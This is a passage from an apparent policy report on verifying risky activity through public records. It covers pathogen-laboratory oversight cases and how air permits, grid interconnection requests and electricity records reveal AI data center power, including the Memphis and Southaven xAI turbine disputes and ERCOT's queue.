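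Since 2003, officials have counted at least 100 discoveries of select agents in places not registered to hold them. In 2014, a worker clearing out a storage room on NIH's campus found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. In January 2024, the select agent program proposed rules in the Federal Register that would require people to report such discoveries and registered BSL-3 laboratories to verify that their facilities work properly.

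British law covers work with nearly any microbe that causes human disease, rather than a short list of agents. An employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, at least 20 working days before first using such a microbe at a site. Experiments with genetically modified organisms in the two highest risk classes need the regulator's consent. Both rules apply to private companies, regardless of who funds the work. Canada goes further and generally requires a license to work with human pathogens. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Inspection Summaries 2024-2025* (2026) covers the inspections that enforce this law.

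Although the laboratories at Pirbright in southern England were licensed, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the site in August 2007 and infected nearby farms. A government research institute shared the site with the vaccine maker Merial. Investigators thought that the virus had probably leaked from old drains leading to the final treatment plant, and that trucks had then carried contaminated soil off the site. The government department that licensed the laboratories was also a major customer of the institute. But because regulators knew which strain each laboratory was using, they could trace the outbreak within days.

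Opponents in the United States argue that broader rules would raise costs and push research to countries with weaker oversight. Critics of the current system object to its list, which can include only threats someone has already thought of. A wider duty to notify would address much of the second objection at modest cost, but regulators could not tell from a notice alone whether it was true.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

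The US government has recently moved away from lists, though only for research it funds. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. A Biden administration policy was due to take effect the next day, and Trump ordered it replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

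The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. These outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. An independent panel must review borderline proposals before an agency funds them. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare their work not risky. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

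The ban covers agents that are not on any list, but it depends on scientists predicting what an experiment will do. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would impede work against infectious disease if they shut research down, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. NTI had made a similar complaint about the original order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, though it also saw promising steps in the order.

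An institution that gets federal money must now report risky experiments even if it funds them from other sources. A private laboratory that gets none is still only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new statute. Purely computational work is also exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its genetic engineering rules to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

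### Boston's ten-year argument over a site

The United States has no rule that keeps high-containment laboratories away from towns, as it does for nuclear reactors. Local zoning applies, and if federal money pays for the building, the funding agency must study the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act. In Boston, opponents used this study to delay a BSL-4 laboratory for years.

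In 2003, NIH agreed to provide about $128 million toward a laboratory on Boston University's medical campus, in a dense part of the city. Residents asked why anyone would study Ebola there and not somewhere remote. They had another reason to worry after learning that three university researchers had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in 2004 while working with a strain they thought was harmless.

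Residents sued in state and federal court. In 2006 a state judge rejected the state's approval of the environmental report because the report had not properly examined the escape of a contagious pathogen or considered other sites. Massachusetts's highest court agreed the next year. NIH then drafted another analysis, which a National Academies panel found "not sound and credible." The university kept building during the dispute and finished in 2008.

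NIH's final assessment in 2012 covered 13 pathogens and accidents ranging from a needlestick to an earthquake. It compared the Boston site with a suburban one and a rural one, and found that the risk to the public was very low at all three. A federal judge accepted the study in 2013. The city's health commission, which requires its own permit for high-containment laboratories, approved BSL-4 work in December 2017.

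The lawsuits forced NIH to analyze accidents it had neglected and to publish the analysis, but they could not make it choose the safest site. The federal act requires an agency to consider a project's consequences and the alternatives, then leaves it free to go ahead. The alternatives were also less realistic by 2012, because the building in Boston had been standing for four years.

The review also could not determine what scientists would study there later. The COVID-19 virus was unknown in 2012, but in 2022 researchers in the building combined the spike protein of its Omicron variant with an early strain. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while the early strain killed all of the mice infected with it. The university's biosafety committee and the city had approved the work. An NIH official said the grant applications had not described it, and the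 university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself.

### Reedley and Las Vegas

The location of the Boston laboratory was public knowledge, but officials found one in Reedley, a California town of about 25,000 people, by accident. In December 2022 a city code officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a garden hose running through a hole in the wall of a warehouse that she thought was empty. Inside she found freezers, thousands of vials, nearly 1,000 mice and people in lab coats.

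In November 2023, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on its investigation of a laboratory in a warehouse in Reedley, California. The occupant, a company that sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests, had moved there from Fresno without getting a local business license. Some vials were labeled with the names of potentially infectious agents, at least 20 in all, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Others were labeled in code or not at all. Local officials also reported a freezer labeled "Ebola" with unlabeled silver bags inside. According to the committee, local officials had trouble getting the CDC to respond until their congressman intervened, and CDC inspectors came in May 2023 but declined to test any samples.

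The CDC disputed the committee's account and said that it had found no evidence of select agents. The inspectors relied on labels and documents, so they could have missed agents that were mislabeled or undocumented. The city destroyed the samples, so nobody can check now. The case shows that a laboratory with no federal grant and no declared select agent could operate without any federal biosafety agency having a reason to visit. The committee did not establish that anyone was making a weapon.

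Prosecutors charged the man behind the company, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling misbranded tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. On January 31, 2026, the FBI and Las Vegas police, acting on a tip, searched a house linked to Zhu. It looked like an ordinary suburban home from the street, but they found refrigerators and containers of unidentified liquids in the garage.

### What satellites missed in the Soviet Union

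A large, purpose-built laboratory is easier to see than one in a garage, but its purpose may be just as hard to guess. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can both use fences, exhaust stacks, backup generators and wastewater treatment tanks, because both grow microbes in fermenters and need protection against leaks.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose. A country may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to put them in a bomb.

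The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it secretly expanded its weapons program at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, shared a site with a factory that made pesticides and other civilian products. The Biopreparat plant was designed to make 300 tons of anthrax agent in less than a year if war came.

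American intelligence suspected some of these sites from satellite images but could not prove what they were for. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that the anthrax came from the laboratory, after interviewing families and mapping where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed less than a gram, possibly only a few milligrams, which is too little for an inspector to notice by counting stock.

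Outsiders learned the scale of the program mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts said the work was defensive. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a staff member told one visitor that scientists there worked with smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. Senior officials promptly denied it.

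The Biological Weapons Convention has never given other governments the right to inspect any of these places. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. Since 1987, members have been asked to submit annual declarations about their high-containment laboratories and biodefense work, but many do not, and no inspectorate checks those submitted. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defense secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. In 2022, members set up a working group that took up verification again.

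UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main anthrax factory, in 1991. Iraq told them that the factory made animal feed, and they could not tell otherwise from the building, even from inside. They made progress by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for about 17 tons. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons program.

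## What construction and environmental permits reveal about a data center

In Iraq, UN inspectors learned more from suppliers' sales records than from walking around the factory. Paperwork can also help outsiders learn about an American data center, and much of it is public. Before a site can open, its builder has to file plans with city, county, state and sometimes federal offices.

In Tennessee, state and local agencies each oversee part of a data center project, according to *Data Centers*, a guide from the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation. Other states divide the work in similar ways. Because no single office approves the whole project, an outsider usually has to combine information from several files to understand the site.

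### What a builder files, and with whom

| Filing | Recipient | When it usually appears | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax abatement agreement | City, county or school district | Often before the company commits to the site | Minimum investment, deadlines, promised jobs |
| Zoning change or site plan | City or county | Before land clearing | Boundaries, building sizes, position of the substation and generators |
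| Construction stormwater permit | State environmental agency | Before land clearing | Area of disturbed ground, planned dates |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Before engines or turbines arrive | Number, model, size and fuel of each machine |
| Building permits | City or county | In stages, until the building is ready to occupy | Floor area, contractors, electrical and cooling equipment |
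| Water and wastewater permits | State agency or local utility | Before the site draws or discharges water | Source, daily volume, sometimes the type of cooling |
| Federal permits, where needed | Depends on the work | Before the work in question | Wetlands, gas pipelines, on-site power plants |

The air permit is often the most useful permit. Air agencies regulate machines that pollute, including a data center's diesel backup generators. Epoch AI finds that many air permit applications contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner.

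How much a company must file depends on how much it could pollute. In Tennessee, a source that emits less than 5 tons a year of any regulated pollutant needs no air permit. Stricter rules generally begin at 100 tons, and the most demanding review before construction applies at 250 tons, or 100 for some industries. A company can stay below a threshold by accepting a limit on its emissions, often by agreeing to run its engines for fewer hours. A permit that limits hours also shows how much the company expects to use the engines.

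Agencies often publish a draft and invite comments before deciding on a larger permit. The South Carolina Department of Environmental Services took comments for 30 days in the summer of 2025 on a "high performance compute center" in Spartanburg, according to its *Response to Comments on Air Quality*. Anyone could view the final documents at the department's office in Columbia.

Water records are less complete. Tennessee requires anyone who takes 10,000 gallons or more a day from a river or well to register, but this doesn't cover a data center that buys its water from the city. That data center may appear in sewer records instead, because separate rules apply to sites that send 25,000 gallons or more of industrial wastewater a day to a public treatment plant.

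The federal government has no general permit for data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A builder might need approval from the Army Corps of Engineers for work in a river, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for a gas pipeline, or from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor. Developers who lease federal land accept closer scrutiny. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) describes Army leases of up to 50 years that require an environmental review and give the agency a right to inspect. That right would let an official onto the site, but it exists to protect the government's property and probably would not entitle anyone to examine a training run.

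None of these offices asks what the computers will run. TDEC lists "digital content" among the things it has no power to regulate, and its stormwater rules are the same for a data center, a restaurant and a factory. If an application meets the environmental requirements, TDEC has to issue the permit. The nearest thing to an exception is a July 2025 presidential order that offers faster federal permitting to data centers with more than 100 MW of new load for AI. A developer seeking this has to claim that the load is for AI, but the order covers both training and inference.

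### From generators to megawatts

If a data center's backup generators have to carry the whole site during a power cut, their combined capacity should be close to its peak facility power. Suppose that an air permit application lists 100 diesel generators, each rated at 3 MW:

- backup capacity: 100 × 3 = 300 MW
- IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 300 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 214 MW
- IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2: 300 ÷ 1.2 = 250 MW

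Some of the generators are probably spares. If one in six is a spare, the others supply 250 MW, and IT power is between 179 and 208 MW. The same list of generators is therefore consistent with an IT power of 179 to 250 MW.

An analyst also has to check whether a rating describes the engine or the generator. Air agencies regulate the diesel engine, so an application may list its horsepower instead of the generator's electrical output. An engine of about 4,400 horsepower, or 3.3 MW, typically drives a 3 MW generator, so converting horsepower directly to megawatts would overstate the site's capacity by about a tenth.

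The error is much bigger when the backup covers only part of the load, which Epoch AI warns is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. At Stargate Abilene, the Congressional Research Service lists 360 MW of on-site gas turbines, but Epoch AI's best estimate of facility power is 147 MW per building, or about 1,180 MW for all eight. Assuming that the turbines matched the load would underestimate the site's power by more than two-thirds.

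One likely reason for a data center to have little backup power is that training can stop during a power cut and resume from the last saved copy, while chatbot customers notice an outage at once. Little backup power may therefore be a weak hint that a site does a lot of training, but it could also mean that the company trusts its grid connection or could not get generators in time.

The total backup generator capacity is more useful as a rough minimum for the site's power demand, since a company has little reason to buy far more backup than it could use. But the total describes the planned site, and the generators may arrive over several years.

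Permits sometimes offer a way to check the estimate. A document for a Google building in Omaha gives the flow of water through its cooling towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

IT power should be somewhat below this figure, because power supplies and lighting give off heat too. If the generator list for the same building suggested 80 MW, an analyst would look for missing backup.

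### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The best-known case of checking permits against observation comes from Memphis. In 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) turned an empty appliance factory there into its first Colossus data center. The company needed electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines. By late August it had nearly 20, with a combined capacity of about 100 MW.

The Shelby County Health Department runs the local air program in Memphis. That month it confirmed that the turbines had no air permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). Local officials argued that temporary turbines were "nonroad engines." This legal category covers movable machines, such as bulldozers and portable generators, which do not need the permits required for fixed sources of pollution.

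xAI's longer-term plan became public when The Daily Memphian received the company's application for an air permit covering 15 permanent turbines, Hardiman reported in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*. Then an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, arranged a flight over the site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. Thermal images released in April 2025 indicated that more than 30 had been running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

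xAI had no permit for its turbines until July 2, 2025, and the dispute was over whether it needed one. The health department confirmed in August 2024 that there was no permit, and the first one it issued covered only the 15 permanent turbines. When critics pointed to the other machines, the department replied that temporary turbines were not pertinent to that application, the Memphis Flyer reported. The department's statements do not support the claim in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and clearly violated them by installing 35.

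| Date | Turbines with an air permit | Turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 0 | nearly 20 |
| April 2025 | 0 | 35 |
| July 2025 | 15 | 24 |
| October 2025 | 15 | 12 |

The July count comes from *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, and the October count comes from a satellite image that the Federation of American Scientists examined. The Shelby County Health Department later announced in its *Public Notice* that the owner wanted to reduce the permitted number from 15 to 12, which matched the October count.

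The permit also required xAI to record startups, shutdowns and fuel use, and to send the records to the department twice a year. A verifier could use the fuel figures to estimate how much electricity the turbines generated in each six-month period. But the figures would not show which computers used the electricity or what they used it for.

Even a correct list of turbines doesn't show how much power the site could draw. The Greater Memphis Chamber described the 15 turbines as emergency backup, while the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy objected that the permit would let nearly 250 MW of turbines run continuously. The local utility expected to supply 300 MW by the fall of 2025, so the site could draw about 300 MW if the turbines were only backup, or about 550 MW if they ran alongside the grid.

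The civil rights organization NAACP and a local environmental group appealed the permit in July 2025. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one that December, after a seven-hour hearing, according to the Tri-State Defender.

### The same dispute in Mississippi

By then xAI was doing much the same thing less than ten miles away. Its second data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but the turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so a search of only Tennessee's air permits would miss them.

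According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a federal lawsuit filed in April, xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The NAACP calculates that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. That is almost seven times the 250 tons a year at which federal law requires the best available pollution controls and a permit before construction.

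Mississippi's regulators held that turbines on trailers did not need a permit. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote, in a passage the NAACP quoted, that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Floodlight then published thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running in Southaven. In March, Mississippi granted a permit for 41 turbines, and the NAACP and its allies appealed the permit in April.

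In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking the court to let it join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The court refused, as Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law.

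Counting turbines from air permits would have given zero in Memphis for about a year and zero in Southaven for more than six months. Photographs gave a much more accurate count, but they could not show whether the turbines were legal, which depended on the definition of a nonroad engine.

Bot Mutiny reports that xAI, while trying to pause the lawsuit, also told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting. No permit application had required this information. The claim is about inference and doesn't show which models xAI trains at the site.

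### Changed plans, closed files and unfamiliar names

In Epoch AI's experience, permits are among the most reliable sources on what a company plans to build, but companies change their plans. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. A permit also may not show whether the owner has installed everything it covers, so analysts compare the permit with recent images.

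Some local governments put every application online, while others make people visit an office or request a copy. Access varies even more between countries. Officials may also resist releasing records. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining records of Google's water use, which the city called a trade secret. The city gave up the case in December 2022, and the records showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

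An outsider may not recognize the name on a permit. The Memphis turbine permit is in the name of CTC Property LLC. The Southaven plant belongs to MZX Tech LLC, which is registered in Wyoming, has its main office in Texas and is wholly owned by xAI. A search for "xAI" in a permit database might miss both. Owning property through a subsidiary is legal and not unusual.

Non-disclosure agreements can keep officials from naming the company behind a data center. In 2018, Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center that a company called Sharka LLC wanted to build. The head of the city's economic development agency knew who was behind Sharka but could not say. About two months later, the city revealed that it was Google. Companies argue that secrecy keeps landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning their plans. It can also keep residents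 from learning who the company is until after their representatives have voted.

The identity of a very large site's owner rarely stays secret for long, but a company that rents the computers can stay hidden much longer. A new tenant may not need any changes to the generators, cooling or building, in which case the owner has no reason to file a new permit.

### New disclosure rules

State legislators introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and passed more than 40, according to the law firm WilmerHale's overview, *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026). Most of the reporting requirements it describes concern water and the environment. Minnesota now makes data centers report how much water they expect to use and where it will come from. California's legislature passed a bill on reporting water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying the state should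 first understand how such rules would affect businesses and their customers. A New York bill, as it stood in March 2026, combined environmental reporting with a requirement to buy renewable power.

The Clean Cloud Act, a bill in Congress, would let the EPA and the Energy Department collect electricity information from data centers and their suppliers. It would give federal officials figures they now have to gather from utilities, companies and local files, but it would not require anyone to report training runs.

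For sites that generate their own power, the dispute over whether portable turbines need permits may matter more than any of these bills. Outsiders usually learn the number and size of the turbines from permit applications, which a company does not have to file if it needs no permit. If other courts agree with the EPA and Judge Brown, developers will have to file those details before they bring in trailer-mounted turbines.

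## What grid connection requests and electricity records reveal

A developer must file an **interconnection request** before drawing hundreds of megawatts from the grid, even though it may be able to bring in gas turbines without a permit. The request is an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large electricity user or a power plant. In the paperwork that follows, the developer describes the planned site in more detail than most permits require, but American utilities keep most of this paperwork confidential.

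Texas is a good example of the process because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes its forms and regular totals. ERCOT also has far more requests from data centers than it can study quickly.

### From application to first power

| Step | What goes on record | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Customer, coordinates, voltage, target date, megawatts by month or year | Statewide totals |
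| Studies | Effect on the grid, upgrades needed, megawatts available each year | Statewide totals by stage; some planned power lines |
| Agreement | Contracted megawatts, deposit, who pays for what | Nothing, unless a public board has to approve the deal |
| Switching on | Approved megawatts, date, who sends live readings to ERCOT | Statewide totals |
| Operation | Peak power and energy used | Statewide totals |

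The developer applies to the local utility, which sends ERCOT a form listing how many megawatts the site will need and when. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration*, every large applicant must also complete a technical survey. Its 69 questions cover the site's GPS coordinates, the site plan, the type of cooling, the size of any backup supply, and the percentages of the load that go to computers and to cooling (ERCOT, 2025). If those percentages are 80 and 20, a verifier with the survey could calculate that the peak PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power, is about 1.25.

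Two of ERCOT's questions indirectly concern what the computers will do. ERCOT asks how far and how fast the load will swing because of the "machine learning computational process," and how much computing the company could shift to a data center outside the ERCOT grid if the site lost its connection. ERCOT needs the answers to keep the grid stable, but a verifier could use them as hints about training and about links between sites. The hints would be weak because the applicant may not have chosen its chips or found a tenant yet, and some answers aren't due until the site goes into service.

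Next, engineers simulate the grid with the new load to see whether lines would overload or voltages become unstable. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, but in June 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission approved a system for studying them in groups, the first of which ERCOT named Batch Zero. According to *ERCOT Update* by ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), each project in the study gets an allocation of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032 and a list of the upgrades it depends on. A developer may get everything it asked for, get part of it, or have to wait.

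The developer also has to show that the project is real. For Batch Zero, it must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, and a company representative must swear to its answers. ERCOT can check a sample of projects by asking for purchase orders, land deals, construction contracts and agreements with end users. The end-user agreements could help a verifier more than anything in a building permit, because they may name the company that will rent the computers.

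Before a large site takes any power from the Texas grid, its utility must get written approval from the grid operator, ERCOT, and then call the control room, according to an ERCOT notice (2025). The utility also tells ERCOT who will provide telemetry, the live readings of the site's load. From then on, ERCOT knows roughly how much grid power the site is using at any moment.

The public knows much less about large electricity customers than ERCOT does. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, lets ERCOT see what utilities collect from these customers but exempts customer-specific information from the state's public records law. An anonymous tracking website, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, describes slide decks of totals as the only public record of the queue. ERCOT does publish a monthly list of proposed generators with their names, counties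 and sizes, so a data center's on-site power plant might appear by name while the data center is only part of a total.

### Why the Texas queue is so long

In December 2024, ERCOT was tracking 63 GW of requests from large users to connect to the grid. The total had reached 226 GW by November 2025, according to ERCOT's *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (2025), and about 474 GW by June 2026. Data centers accounted for roughly 90 percent of the June total. Demand on the entire ERCOT grid peaked at about 85.5 GW in August 2023.

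Very little of this has been built. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives ERCOT's breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 |
| Under review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22.0 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed operating | 5.9 |
| **Total** | **445.8** |

The operating sites, which include cryptocurrency mines and factories, make up 1.3 percent of the total. Their 5.9 GW may be more than they have ever used at one time, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) adds up each site's highest recorded load, whenever it occurred.

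Developers will build some of the other projects later, since the requests extend through 2033. But ERCOT says its own demand forecasts are wrong because so many data centers have applied prematurely (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first three months of 2026 (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*). In a later update with the same title, Billo expected large users totaling 3.9 GW to switch on in the last quarter of the year.

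Grid connection requests overstate how much data center capacity will be built, partly because companies file duplicates. A company that wants a single 500 MW data center may apply in three places and build wherever it can get power first, which adds 1,500 MW to the queues. Some developers also speculate, securing land and a place in the queue before they have a tenant, because a site with a grid connection is worth much more than one without.

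Senate Bill 6 is meant to discourage both by directing the commission to write standards for sites above 75 MW. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the land and make a financial commitment. They must also disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. The commission published a draft rule in March 2026, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

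These measures probably won't remove every phantom project. An applicant does not have to disclose a duplicate request in Ohio or Virginia. The Batch Zero deposit for a 500 MW site is $25 million, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $14 billion it would cost to build the site, and a developer that withdraws can get at least part of the deposit back. The building cost is based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4.

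By late July 2026, ERCOT had excluded 315 connection requests, totaling 274 GW, because they had no qualifying study by the deadline. It had excluded another 47 because the developers missed the deadline for submitting a computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. The 326 requests still provisionally eligible for Batch Zero totaled about 205 GW, more than twice the grid's 2023 peak demand.

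On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects, and ERCOT paused both Batch Zero and its approvals to switch on new data centers of 75 MW or more, according to a presentation by ERCOT (2026). Developers must disclose who owns and controls each project, and ERCOT must refuse to connect any project whose developer does not comply, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit in December.

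Threatening to withhold power may get better answers than a request alone. Earlier in 2026, Texas surveyed data centers about their water use, and most operators ignored the survey, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. An AI regulator that could delay a grid connection would have similar leverage, at least until the site was running.

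The inflated queue is a very poor forecast of how much computing Texas will have, but it is much better as a list of places to check, because ruling out a false lead takes only some time and a satellite image. Sites missing from the list are a bigger problem for a verifier who uses it this way. A 75 MW data center, at a peak PUE of 1.4 and about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, would hold about 64,000 H100-equivalents. At a third of their maximum 8-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 27 days. Training at 16-bit precision, which halves the maximum speed, would take about 54 days. A company could therefore stay just under the Texas limit and still train a model above California's compute threshold.

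### Requested, contracted and metered power

News reports about a data center's electricity often mix up three quantities. **Requested capacity** is what the developer asked for. **Contracted capacity** is what the utility has agreed to supply, often in stages over several years. **Metered use** is what the site has taken from the grid, measured as peak power in megawatts and as energy in megawatt-hours.

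Suppose a company requests 500 MW, signs a contract for 300 MW and uses 108,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month:

- average power: 108,000 ÷ (30 × 24) = 150 MW
- likely capacity, if average use is 80 percent of it: 150 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 188 MW
- likely capacity, if average use is 60 percent of it: 150 ÷ 0.6 = 250 MW

The site's likely capacity is at most half the amount requested. Its contracted capacity is a closer estimate but still too high, perhaps because the company has not finished installing its chips. The monthly bill is the best evidence of how much electricity the site used, but it is weak evidence of the highest load the site could reach.

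Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility, made some of these figures public for xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. It said an existing substation supplied 8 MW and a new one would add 142 MW, for a total of 150 MW. xAI then sought another 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the utility, has to approve very large new customers. Its board approved the first 150 MW at a public meeting in November 2024, months before the new substation was ready.

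An outsider can use such records to date each increase in power supply and put an upper limit on its size. The full 300 MW could support between 214 and 250 MW of IT power, depending on the peak PUE. An outsider can calculate this without a photograph of the roof or knowledge of which chips are inside.

A grid connection's capacity limits only the power a data center draws from the grid. By late August 2024, xAI had brought in gas turbines that could supply more than twelve times as much power as its original 8 MW connection. That connection alone could have run only a few thousand of the 100,000 Nvidia chips that xAI soon said it had installed. An analyst who relied on the 8 MW figure would have mistaken one of the world's largest AI data centers for a fairly ordinary one.

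### Electricity that never passes through the grid's meter

According to the Congressional Research Service, a data center operator can buy power from the local utility, sign a contract with a particular power plant elsewhere, or generate electricity on site. Electricity bought under a contract with a distant plant still arrives through the utility, so the grid's meter records it. The size of the contract can mislead readers, though, because it need not match the size of any one data center.

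Behind-the-meter power is the real gap. The full sum is:

facility power = power from the grid + on-site generation − power sent to the grid

If the grid's meter shows 150 MW and on-site turbines supply 100 MW, the data center is using 250 MW. A battery can move some of that use to a different hour, but this makes little difference over a month. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter. The energy data company Enverus estimates that 23 projects in Texas, totaling about 12 GW, have bypassed the grid connection queue by planning their own generation. That is about twice the load of all the large users that ERCOT had observed operating in April. Developers have proposed similar projects elsewhere, including 1.8 GW of on-site gas generation in Cheyenne, Wyoming.

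Fuel records can fill part of the gap. Imagine that a pipeline delivers gas containing 24,000 million British thermal units (Btu) of energy a day to a data center's turbines. One megawatt-hour equals 3.412 million Btu, so:

- energy in the gas: 24,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 3.412 ≈ 293 MW
- electricity at 30 percent efficiency: 293 × 0.30 ≈ 88 MW
- electricity at 40 percent efficiency: 293 × 0.40 ≈ 117 MW

A verifier who knew the turbine model could narrow this range considerably. Interstate pipelines in the United States must post their scheduled deliveries at each point every day, so anyone could do this calculation for some sites. Many data centers will instead get their gas from a local distributor or a pipeline within one state, for which less public data is available.

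A data center can also connect directly to a nearby power plant. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) calls a customer a **co-located load** if it connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. If a plant produces 1,000 MW and sends only 700 MW to the grid, the other 300 MW goes to the data center or to the plant's own equipment, but the meter at the grid connection records only the 700 MW.

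Senate Bill 6 makes some of these arrangements visible. If a data center above the 75 MW threshold wants to share a connection with a power plant that was already operating on its own in September 2025, the plant's owner must generally notify ERCOT. Once ERCOT has the necessary information, it has up to 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the plan, reject it or attach conditions, and it posts its decision online without the confidential parts. But the review is meant to protect other customers' supply, and Vegas notes that it does not cover a new plant built together with a data center.

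FERC, which regulates the interstate grid outside Texas, has been revising the rules for large users since October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to consider national standards. That December it ordered PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write clear rules for co-located load, according to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* reports that an existing plant in PJM's region may not withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a data center until the necessary grid upgrades are in service.

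On June 18, 2026, FERC found most grid operators' rules for large users inadequate and told the operators to develop better ones suited to their regions, Utility Dive reported. The orders give guidance on what the rules should contain but do not impose a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026). The information developers submit may therefore continue to vary by region. FERC's purpose is to connect customers fairly and keep the grid reliable, which does not require it to publish a list of data centers.

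### Who collects consumption figures

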